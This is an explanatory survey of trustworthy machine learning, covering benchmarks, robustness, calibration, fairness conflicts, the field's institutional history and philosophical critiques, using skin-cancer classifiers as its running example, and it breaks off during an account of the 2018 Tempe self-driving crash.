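# Trustworthy machine learning: how the field arose and whether its tests match its aims

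## What the field tries to measure, and the basic terms

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of whether people can rely on models that computers learn from data. It took shape between about 2016 and 2023, as these models came into use in cars, hospitals and other safety-critical settings, where an error can kill, injure or do comparable harm. Researchers look beyond average accuracy and ask whether a model keeps working when conditions change, whether someone can trick it, whether its errors come with a warning, whether it leaks private data, whether it treats groups of people alike and whether anyone can understand its output. Policy documents often use a broader term, trustworthy AI, for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

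### How a network learns to read skin images

Most of the models this field studies are deep neural networks. A program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs is a useful example, because researchers have built many such programs and tested them in many ways.

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A deep network passes those numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results, and the last layer produces one score for each possible diagnosis. During training, the computer runs the network on an image that a doctor has already diagnosed. It calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is large when the network gives the right diagnosis a low score. It then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to shrink the penalty, and moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats this many times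 over the whole collection of images.

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) started from a network already trained on about 1.28 million photographs of ordinary objects. They replaced its last layer and continued training all the layers, using 127,463 skin images for training and tuning. They gave the program only pixels and disease labels, without any rules about colours or borders.

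A formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so the results are positive and add up to one. With a score of 2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", softmax gives e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, for malignant and 0.12 for benign. Someone still has to choose the threshold for ordering a biopsy. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for a biopsy.

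### The held-out test, and why it became normal

A large network can memorise its training images, so a good result on those proves little. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled images before training, called a held-out test set, and count the network's errors on them. Esteva and colleagues held out 1,942 images with biopsy results and made sure that photographs of the same lesion never appeared in both the training and test sets. On samples of these images the network performed about as well as a panel of at least 21 dermatologists.

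*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that the average error on a test set is a good estimate of the error on new cases if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning drawn at random from one fixed source. If a classifier gets 90% of 2,000 such images right, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. In practice, "i.i.d. test data" usually means a random slice of the same collection that supplied the training images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) adds that a team that tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will overestimate its accuracy, because the choice itself depended on the test data.

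The habit also has an institutional origin, which Freiesleben and Zezulka trace to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded artificial intelligence research for decades but had trouble telling whether any of it was progressing. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public training data and a score on unseen data. This let a funder compare rival claims by a single number.

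A modern benchmark consists of a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. On ImageNet, the benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, the reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers adopted several new techniques because they lowered the error. A new method now has to beat the best existing score before most researchers will take it seriously.

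### What accuracy leaves out

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare conditions. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* reports 91.47% accuracy across eight skin conditions, but the network recognised 98.52% of moles and only 76.19% of squamous cell carcinomas, which are cancers. Moles make up more than half of the training images in that dataset, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, so overall accuracy depends mostly on them. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates for each condition. Neither measure distinguishes a missed melanoma from a needless biopsy.

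The choice of test images also greatly affects how accurate a program appears. Esteva and colleagues removed blurry and distant photographs from their test set, and they wrote that the network still needed evaluation in a real clinic. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed a 2019 contest in which 64 teams trained programs on images from Vienna and Barcelona. The best program reached 82.0% balanced accuracy on the Vienna test images, which came from an earlier benchmark, and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had designed to resemble everyday practice. Barcelona had also supplied training images, so the gap cannot be due to an unfamiliar hospital. Much of it probably comes from harder and messier pictures.

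Accuracy also doesn't measure how a network arrives at its answers. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) contrast robust cues with spurious ones, such as a highway that often appears in the background of car pictures. Suppose the doctors in one clinic draw ink marks mostly around suspicious moles. A network trained on that clinic's images could do well by detecting ink. It would do just as well on held-out images from the same clinic, but it would fail wherever doctors leave the skin unmarked.

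### Shifts, attacks and confidence

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) divides shifts into two forms. In a covariate shift, a term statisticians use more strictly, the images look different but the set of correct labels stays the same, as when a clinic buys a new camera. In a new-class shift, the images belong to none of the classes in the training data. The 2019 contest included such images, for example of scars and eczema, which the programs were supposed to mark as unknown. Combalia and colleagues found that the programs did so correctly 6% of the time, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists, although the programs beat the experts on most of the familiar diseases. The 25 best programs labelled 47.1% of the unfamiliar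 images as malignant.

The type of shift depends on the labels as well as the images. A disease absent from the training data is a new class for a program that names diseases, but a covariate shift for one that outputs only "benign" or "malignant", because one of those two labels is still correct.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker usually leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the pixels in small steps to increase the loss, which training tries to reduce. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) did this to a skin classifier that was right on 87.6% of unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 0% when they had access to the network itself, and to 37.9% when they had to prepare the changes on a separately trained network of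 the same design.

The two results differ because the threat model differs. A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who wants an insurer's program to approve unnecessary surgery and who can alter the image file before sending it. A robustness figure means little without a threat model. It also means little if the attack was generic, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence under test.

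A confidence score is a number attached to a prediction and meant to be low when the prediction is likely to be wrong. The simplest is the largest softmax output, 0.88 in the example above. In selective classification, the program withholds its answer when the score is below some cut-off, and a doctor looks at the image instead. The related task of out-of-distribution detection is to recognise inputs that do not come from the training distribution. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that nothing in the system flags.

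Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The skin classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked was overconfident even on unaltered inputs, with an average confidence of 94.1% and an accuracy of 87.6%. Under the strongest attack, its average confidence was 100.0% and every answer was wrong.

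Good calibration does not prevent silent failures. A program that attaches 88% confidence to every image and is right 88% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the errors. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) directly measured the ability to find errors by averaging the error rate over all possible confidence cut-offs. For a classifier that labels skin lesions benign or malignant, this average was about 0.5% on familiar kinds of image and about 49%, close to chance, on lesion subtypes missing from the training data.

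### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers who use a score on a set of puzzles as a measure of intelligence have to justify doing so. The ImageNet contest illustrates the difficulty. It counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among five guesses, so the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" received full credit for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

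Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a feature of the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same score may support a modest conclusion but not a more ambitious one. Separate evidence is needed for each step from this dataset to similar datasets, then to the task in general, and then to a decision about using the model.

The 2019 skin contest shows how easily the steps can be confused. Its test set has 8,238 images, of which 2,047 belong to the unknown category. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* leaves those out, because its program handles only the eight conditions it was trained on, and reports results on the remaining 6,191. This is a fair test of telling the eight conditions apart but a poor test of diagnosing patients in a clinic, where nobody removes the unfamiliar conditions beforehand.

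### The properties grouped under "trustworthy"

Researchers have no agreed list of the properties that make machine learning trustworthy. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) starts with the properties that an older field, trustworthy computing, set out for ordinary software, and adds others including accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. The survey *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* (2022) includes environmental well-being. Definitions still vary between research communities, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. The properties below appear most often.

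| Property | What researchers typically measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers on new data from the training source |
| Robustness to shift | Loss of accuracy with another camera, hospital or patient population |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy that remains under attack, for a stated threat model |
| Reliable confidence | Calibration, and how well low scores pick out the errors |
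| Fairness | Differences between groups in error rates or in rates of positive outcomes |
| Privacy | An attacker's success at telling whose data were in the training set, or a proven limit on the influence of any one record |
| Explainability | Change in the output when someone blanks out the parts an explanation highlights, or how much explanations help people decide |
| Safety | Frequency and severity of harmful errors in a stated use |
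| Accountability and transparency | Mostly whether records and audits show who is responsible and how the system works |

A good result in one row implies little about the next, and sometimes the data needed for a row do not exist. For example, the images in the 2019 contest had no skin-tone labels with which to check whether the programs worked equally well on dark and light skin.

Some of the aims directly conflict. *Landseer* (2026), a study of how defences for machine learning combine, measures fairness by demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive outcomes across groups. Another common definition requires equal error rates. Suppose 10% of patients in one group and 2% in another have melanoma. A flawless classifier would flag 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, so its error rates would be equal, at zero, but it would violate demographic parity. To flag both groups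 at the same rate, it would have to misclassify some patients. Demographic parity therefore seems the wrong definition for a skin classifier, though the case for it is stronger in hiring.

Other conflicts are matters of degree. Finlayson and colleagues cite studies in which making models more robust to adversarial inputs made them less accurate on ordinary ones, so a hospital would have to weigh occasional fraud against everyday misdiagnosis. Differential privacy, the standard technique for protecting individual records, adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. Some skin conditions have fewer than 300 training images, and the noise could reduce accuracy most for the conditions with the fewest.

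*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), a position paper, argues that the properties of trustworthy AI can conflict because each requires a model to stay stable under a different kind of change: a new environment for robustness, a different group membership for fairness, and the removal of one person's data for privacy. The paper proposes that models of cause and effect can reduce these trade-offs, but it cites only early results for privacy.

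### Kinds of evidence

Grant calls, conference programmes, standards and laws are good evidence of what institutions wanted and when they began to pay for it, but not that any system has these properties. Accident reports provide more direct evidence of harm. Investigators can reconstruct a failure in detail and establish that this kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but a handful of investigated cases doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the uses in which nothing went wrong.

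A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, such as all changes to an image that are below a certain size. Wing proposes including the assumptions about the data in the statement to be proved, which would then be that a model has a certain property given data of a certain kind. Such a proof does not apply to a clinic's images if they are of another kind. Some properties, such as transparency, have no formal definition, so they cannot be proved.

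In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing, such as the camera or the attack, and keeps the rest fixed, so it is possible to tell what caused a drop in performance. But the researcher chooses which changes to test, and real clinics may differ in other ways. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better attack may succeed later. Studies of systems in use include real patients and the staff who override or ignore the program, but many things vary together in these studies, so causes are hard to separate.

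Test suites run many models through the same collection of benchmarks. They are the easiest way to compare models, and the main worry about them is construct validity, meaning whether the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. Reviews of published papers and surveys of practitioners are evidence of which checks people run, which they skip, and the reasons they give. They cannot show that a popular check works, and survey results depend on who chose to answer.

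Safety engineers combine such pieces in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a skin classifier, the case would have to specify the clinic, the camera, the patients and the doctor's part in the decision before any accuracy figure could count as evidence.

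## How the field got its name: grants, conferences and counts of papers

Computer scientists applied the word "trustworthy" to ordinary software well before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Trustworthy AI*, Jeannette Wing starts the history in 1999, when the US National Academies published the report *Trust in Cyberspace*, which laid the foundations of a research area called trustworthy computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computer science, then supported the area under a series of programme titles: Trusted Computing from 2001, Cyber Trust from 2004, Trustworthy Computing from 2007, and Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace from 2011.

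Industry took up the word at about the same time. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo called "Trustworthy Computing", which referred to an internal white paper with four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The first three can describe software, but business integrity describes the company that sells it. Two decades later, by Wing's account, "trustworthy" had come to mean reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability, but not business integrity. Researchers were using the word for products and no longer for the firms behind them, and philosophers later objected to this use.

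Wing argues that AI needs a longer list of properties than traditional software. Engineers can mostly describe traditional software as a machine that moves between definite states, whereas a learned model's behaviour depends on probabilities and on its training data. Besides accuracy, robustness, fairness and the other additions already mentioned, she includes ethical collection of data and ethical use of the results, and she leaves room for properties "yet to be identified". She took inspiration for the list from the researchers around FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency later renamed FAccT. Her list therefore combines the concerns of the community that protected software against failures and attackers with those of the community that studied how algorithms treat people.

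Wing had reason to stress continuity between the old area and the new one. She spent 2002–2003 at Microsoft Research, promoted trustworthy computing at NSF from 2007, and wrote the article to rally support for a research programme. Grant records support her account of one important link. The Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme also funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, on whose advisory board she sat.

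### Security researchers

The Center grew out of research on attacks. In 2018, before the grant began, David Evans of the University of Virginia helped organise a workshop in Luxembourg called Dependable and Secure Machine Learning. He described it on his group's blog as a workshop on trustworthy machine learning (UVA SRG, *USENIX Security 2018*, 2018). He then became one of the Center's founding members.

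Penn State announced the grant, $9.98 million over five years, for a team led by its computer scientist Patrick McDaniel, with members at Stanford, Berkeley, UC San Diego, Virginia and Wisconsin. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that the NSF programme had a portfolio of $78.2 million for more than 225 new projects, so the Center received about an eighth of the money.

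On the project's page in an online research archive, CPS-VO's *SaTC*, the team divided its work into three lines, according to what an attacker does:

- **Attacks on a finished model.** Someone feeds the model adversarial examples. The team wanted formal measures of how robust a defence is, and of what an attack costs.
- **Attacks during training.** Someone corrupts the data from which the model learns. The team wanted training methods that resist this.
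- **Abuse and theft.** Someone uses a model to generate fake content, or copies a model by interacting with it.

All three lines of work involve an attacker. A skin classifier could do well on all of them and still fail, without any attack, at a clinic that uses a different camera. Fairness and explainability aren't among the three either.

Some security researchers worried that even their work on attackers was too far from practice. At the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a group led by Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, held a workshop on security and privacy. In their call for papers, *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), they complained that much of the field studied problems that were mathematically convenient but hard to relate to real threats. Their main example was robustness within an "Lp ball", the set of all inputs within a fixed mathematical distance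 of the original, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 3%. The organisers called achieving this robustness a "toy" problem. Researchers had mostly failed to solve it, and a solution would still be far from making a malware detector or a voice assistant secure.

The organisers also questioned who the adversary was. Fairness research usually assumes that a model's owner wants to fix it, but the organisers pointed out that owners may lack the incentive. They invited methods for making a model fairer from the outside, treating its owner as the adversary.

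In May 2022 Papernot announced a new conference, SaTML, with McDaniel and himself as co-chairs of the programme committee (Papernot, 2022, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). It first met in February 2023 in Raleigh, North Carolina. The security community had widened its definition of the field. The IEEE call for papers listed attacks, defences and the verification of models near the top, but further down it included privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability.

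The second SaTML, in Toronto in 2024, published 34 papers. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms and hold their makers to account, was one of the keynote speakers (Wyllie, 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*). Sessions on attacks filled most of the last day. Papernot remarked that a community that had begun in workshops now had its own home.

### The broader meaning

The Trustworthy ML Initiative, a network for researchers and newcomers, defined trustworthy machine learning broadly from the start, as work on models that are explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal and robust as well as accurate. (Causal models represent what brings about an outcome, not just what tends to accompany it.) The founders worried that the literature had grown so fast that newcomers had no clear place to start and early-career researchers struggled to get noticed.

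In December 2020, the new Trustworthy ML Initiative held a social event, *In ML we trust* (2020), at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. On its panel, Besmira Nushi of Microsoft, Kush Varshney of IBM and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University discussed trustworthy machine learning "in the wild". Adversarial robustness was one of several topics, along with explainability, fairness and differential privacy.

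A year earlier, Wing's university, Columbia, had tried to bring the separate communities together at its Symposium on Trustworthy AI, held from 30 October to 1 November 2019. The participants included specialists in formal verification, security, privacy, fairness and machine learning, and their research agenda ranged from mathematical specification to social norms and law. By then NSF had also named "Trustworthy AI" as one of six themes for its new national AI institutes.

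Teachers had to choose which parts of the field to fit into a course. Mucsányi and colleagues wrote their textbook for a course first taught at the University of Tübingen in the winter of 2022–2023. It covers performance outside the training distribution, explainability, uncertainty and evaluation. It leaves out fairness, privacy, security, abuse, environmental cost and governance, though they consider these core parts of the field too. A student of this book and a member of the Center could both truthfully say that they worked on trustworthy machine learning, even though their work might overlap only on adversarial examples.

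### The European guidelines

European policymakers used the word for a still wider set of demands. The European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group, which published draft ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, as the Open Knowledge Foundation reports. People must oversee the system and stay in control of it. The system must be safe and technically sound, protect personal data, be transparent in how it works and treat people fairly whatever their background. It should also benefit society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for what it does.

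Researchers can test a model directly for only some of these requirements. A hospital can measure how much accuracy a skin classifier loses with a new camera. To find out whether there is proper human oversight, it has to check which staff read the program's output, how much time they have, and whether they may overrule it. A model with excellent test results could fall short of the guidelines simply because of where it is installed.

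The European guidelines widely influenced the field's vocabulary. The Mozilla Foundation built on the concept in a white paper, and the White House issued an executive order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in December 2020. *Trustworthy AI*, a philosophical chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that the guidelines probably did more than any other document to make the concept prominent. It finds them conceptually underdeveloped but values their concrete policy recommendations, many of which readers can assess without accepting the concept.

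### When the large conferences adopted the term

The term "trustworthy machine learning" entered mainstream machine learning in 2020, judging by calls for papers. According to the textbook from Tübingen, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has had it as an explicit topic since that year. In the 2020 call, the organisers listed "Trustworthy Machine Learning" as one of seven subject areas, alongside deep learning and optimisation, and gave accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples.

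In 2020, ICML's organisers grouped these subjects under one name. Researchers had certainly been submitting papers on them before then. The calls for ICML in 2018 and 2019 had no list of topics, so the organisers did not add this area to an existing list.

NeurIPS grouped these topics differently. Its *Call For Papers* for 2018 puts "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" and "Privacy, Anonymity, and Security" as separate entries in a long alphabetical list of applications that also includes game playing and music modelling. Two years later, NeurIPS (2020) moved fairness, accountability and privacy to a new heading, "Social Aspects of ML", together with AI safety. That year, an author with a paper on fairness would have submitted it to one big conference as trustworthy machine learning and to NeurIPS as a social aspect of machine learning.

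ICML kept its heading but changed the examples listed under it. The 2022 call for papers gave the same examples as the 2020 call. By 2026, the call had added reliability, interpretability and safety, and had dropped accountability, the one item that chiefly concerned people and organisations. The list ends in "etc.", so papers on accountability are still welcome. The 2026 workshops included "Trustworthy AI for Good" and one on how memorisation affects "trustworthy foundation models" (foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks).

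### What counts of papers show

Calls for papers show what organisers wanted, but not what researchers wrote. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review six years of papers from TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology. Several of them have organised the workshop, so they know the material well but also have a stake in its importance. The proceedings grew from 8 papers in 2021 to 41 in 2026, for a total of 144.

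They sorted the papers into six topics, which they adapted from two test suites for language models, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM. They added explainability because it dominated the early years. One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same with the same instructions. All three gave identical labels to 87 of the 144 papers. The human labeller decided the other 57 after looking at the models' suggestions. A paper could have more than one label, or none.

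| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 | 38 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 29 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

"Truthfulness" covers invented facts, faithfulness to sources, calibration and uncertainty. It has the most papers overall, although the first two editions had none. The growth is almost certainly real, even though those editions had only 16 papers between them. If a quarter of all such papers had already been about truthfulness, a batch of 16 would contain none only about 1% of the time.

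The count of zero is less reliable than the growth, because it depends on the labelling rule. Labellers were told to mark only a paper's primary focus. Gupta and colleagues describe early work at the workshop which argued that models must quantify their own uncertainty, but the table lists that work under other topics.

Fairness's share of the workshop's papers fell from 31% (5 of the first 16) to 15% in 2026 (6 of 41). Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most consistent theme, and the number of papers on it has stayed between two and seven a year, but the workshop has become five times as large. Explainability's share also fell, from more than half in the first two years to about a third in 2026, even though it returned to prominence that year with 13 papers.

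The methods labeled "explainability" had changed too. Early papers mostly tried to identify which input words influenced a decision. Much of the work in 2026 was mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine or alter a network's internal activity to find out what each part does.

#### How far the labellers agreed

The two language models matched the human's first labels on 92.2% and 90.5% of individual decisions. High agreement is easy to reach here because most papers lack most labels. Someone who ticked no boxes would match the final labels on 82% of decisions.

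Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses a label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the human and each model was about 0.88 for privacy, and about 0.65 and 0.67 for truthfulness. It was lowest, at 0.53 and 0.51, for machine ethics and safety, the two topics that gained the most papers between 2021 and 2026.

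For example, the labellers disagreed about a 2023 paper on how the language model GPT-3 responds to sensitive topics and differently worded prompts. The human labelled it as ethics and safety, Claude chose truthfulness, and Nova chose both labels and added robustness. All three choices are reasonable, so a different human labeller could have produced a noticeably different table. Only one person made the final decisions, so nobody knows how different it would have been.

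Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the trends arose because research on trust follows new capabilities. At the 2023 workshop, the first after the release of ChatGPT, robustness, privacy and truthfulness each had six papers. The explanation is plausible, but the workshop also grew from 8 papers to 28 that year, and a larger programme would cover more topics anyway. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the pattern in retrospect, from four such events.

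#### What keyword counts miss

Gupta and colleagues compared the TrustNLP workshop with four major language-processing conferences to check whether it was typical. They searched the titles of the conferences' main-track papers for 30 keywords, such as "fairness", "jailbreak" and "hallucination", and used Claude to classify the 2,169 papers they found. The mix of topics was close to that at TrustNLP.

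The choice of keywords partly determines such a result. A list with many words for attacks will return many papers about attacks and miss relevant papers whose titles use other words. *Strength in Numbers: Estimating Confidence of Large Language Models by Prompt Agreement*, a paper at TrustNLP itself, is about whether a model's confidence can be trusted, yet its title has none of the 14 keywords that Gupta and colleagues give as examples. The search can also return irrelevant papers, because words like "alignment" and "bias" have older technical meanings in language processing and statistics. The second stage, in which Claude read the abstracts, could remove some of those papers but could not recover papers the search had missed.

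A larger gap is distribution shift. The labelling instructions for "robustness" mention attacks, defences, jailbreaks and altered inputs, but not ordinary changes between training and use. The Tübingen textbook has about a hundred pages on performance outside the training distribution. A doctor who tests a diagnostic program at a second hospital is studying the same problem, but may publish in a medical journal without using the word "trustworthy". Counts like these are good evidence of what people who use the label work on, but much weaker evidence of how much research exists on the underlying problems.

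### The overlap with AI safety

AI safety is another name for research on preventing harm from AI systems. It has no settled boundary with trustworthy machine learning, and each has been treated as part of the other. The organisers of SafeML, a workshop at ICLR in 2019, treated safety as the broader category. They invited researchers in fairness, privacy and security as well as value alignment, which aims to give AI systems goals that match what people want. In 2020 ICML's organisers encouraged work on AI safety separately from their list of topics. By 2026 they had made it one of the examples under trustworthy machine learning.

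Some researchers used both "trustworthy" and "safe". McDaniel described the goal of his Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning as "a new science of safe machine learning", meaning technology that attackers could not exploit to hurt its users. The workshop series that began in Luxembourg in 2018 had added safety and alignment to its topics by 2025, according to DSML's *Dependable and Secure Machine Learning*.

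Safety research and trustworthy machine learning differ in emphasis. The SafeML organisers divided safety into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (ensuring that people can monitor and control the system). Robustness and assurance have close counterparts in trustworthy machine learning, but specification is absent from the short lists that ICML and the Trustworthy ML Initiative used in 2020.

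The omission matters because most tests assume the goal is correct. Suppose an insurer trains a program to predict which skin operations it has paid for, then uses the program to decide which operations patients need. The program might be accurate, well calibrated and hard to attack, and still recommend the wrong treatment, because past payments are a poor guide to medical need. A test set made from the same payment records would not reveal this. The SafeML organisers expected such problems to get worse as systems became more advanced and better at optimising badly specified objectives.

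### Is "trustworthy" the wrong word?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the name came from inside the European expert group. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He was not proud of the group's guidelines, which he described as a compromise, but he also called them the best document in the world on the subject.

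The argument depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. People who rely on a clock are disappointed when it stops, but people who trust a friend feel betrayed when the friend breaks a promise, because they had counted on the friend's good will or sense of obligation. If trust always involves this kind of expectation, nothing without motives can be trustworthy, and calling a classifier trustworthy is a category mistake. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection to decades of philosophical work on trust and to the premise that trust requires a human quality that technologies lack.

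The same paper argues that if people call AI systems trustworthy, they may start to hold the systems responsible when something goes wrong, although only people and organisations can answer for harm. After a missed melanoma, for example, a hospital might blame the program instead of asking who bought it, who tested it and who decided to use it without a second opinion.

Metzinger also thought the label was flattering, and called the story of trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019) lends this some support, reporting that the experts who wrote the ethics guidelines also had to advise the Commission on how to strengthen Europe's competitiveness in AI. A group with both tasks has a reason to prefer a word that reassures customers, though that doesn't show that its requirements are too weak.

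*Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a Tagesspiegel Background commentary on a later Commission white paper, adds that a government or company could use robust, reliable and largely transparent systems for purposes the Commission would reject. For example, a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also better at tracking dissidents. The commentary still calls the continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

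Other philosophers want to keep the term, and *Keep Trusting* defends it against the charge that it is a category mistake. One reply is that the word can be a technical term. When ICML's organisers used "trustworthy machine learning" as a heading for fairness, privacy and robustness, they attributed no motives to any model, and researchers could submit papers under it without believing that a network can keep a promise. People also call bridges and maps trustworthy without confusion.

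This reply seems to answer the charge of nonsense, but it does less to answer the worry about flattery, because people outside the field take the word in its ordinary sense. A patient who learns that a diagnostic program is "trustworthy" will probably conclude that its advice is safe to follow, when researchers may only have shown that it resists small changes to an image's pixels. This is a problem of construct validity, and it would remain if everyone switched to "reliable" or "robust", which also have everyday meanings.

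In July 2026, philosophers and machine learning researchers held a workshop at ICML in Seoul, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), subtitled "What Counts As Trustworthy?" The organisers asked researchers who claim that a model is explainable or reliable to consider what practitioners, policymakers and affected users understand by those words. They also wanted the community to review whether its mathematical objectives for training and evaluation take account of philosophers' analyses of the same concepts.

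## Accidents, safety standards and government programmes that created the demand

Engineers were asking whether they could rely on neural networks long before there were conferences on the subject. Bishop (1994) wrote in *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation* that industry made limited use of networks because it was hard to show that a trained one would stay reliable in routine use. His example was a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

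Bishop was concerned with inputs unlike the training data. Training usually minimises an average error. If that error is the squared difference between output and correct answer, then with plenty of data it comes close to

E = ∫ (y(x) − t(x))² p(x) dx + a constant,

where y(x) is the network's output for the input x, t(x) is the average correct answer, and p(x) is how densely the training data cover inputs like x. Where p(x) is nearly zero, even a huge mistake adds almost nothing to E. Training therefore does little to correct it, and a test set from the same source will rarely reveal it. Bishop proposed estimating p(x) from the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever the estimate is low. This is an early form of out-of-distribution detection. It can't catch a mistake on an input that looks familiar.

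Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships and industrial plant, also worked with Aston University on guidelines for assessing neural networks. In *Practical assessment of neural network applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues tested the guidelines on two applications and found them workable, but thought that the technology needed more standardisation and that its developers needed better habits.

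By the early 2000s networks had found uses in medicine, process control and defence, mostly to give advice that a person could ignore. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, blamed this on the lack of a convincing safety argument. A British defence standard required arguments of two kinds, from testing the software and from analysing it. Researchers had put their effort into better test results, and had little to offer in the way of analysis, because a network's behaviour is spread over its weights in a form nobody can read. Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria:

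- The network computes the intended function, or at least a part of it that engineers can show to be safe.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that learning something new does not spoil what it already got right.
- It copes with inputs outside the specified set.
- It produces no hazardous output, whatever the input.

The last is the easiest to enforce from outside, for example with a simple program that blocks outputs beyond fixed limits, and the first is much harder. Kurd and Kelly also suggested letting a network learn during development and then freezing it, which keeps the safety argument valid but makes the network less adaptable. Progress was slow, and *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2019) still reported that people considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe.

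### The Tempe crash

By then car makers and technology companies were testing learned systems on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had been driving the car for about 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated, and most of what follows comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

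The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a likely goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the likely goal was to continue along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

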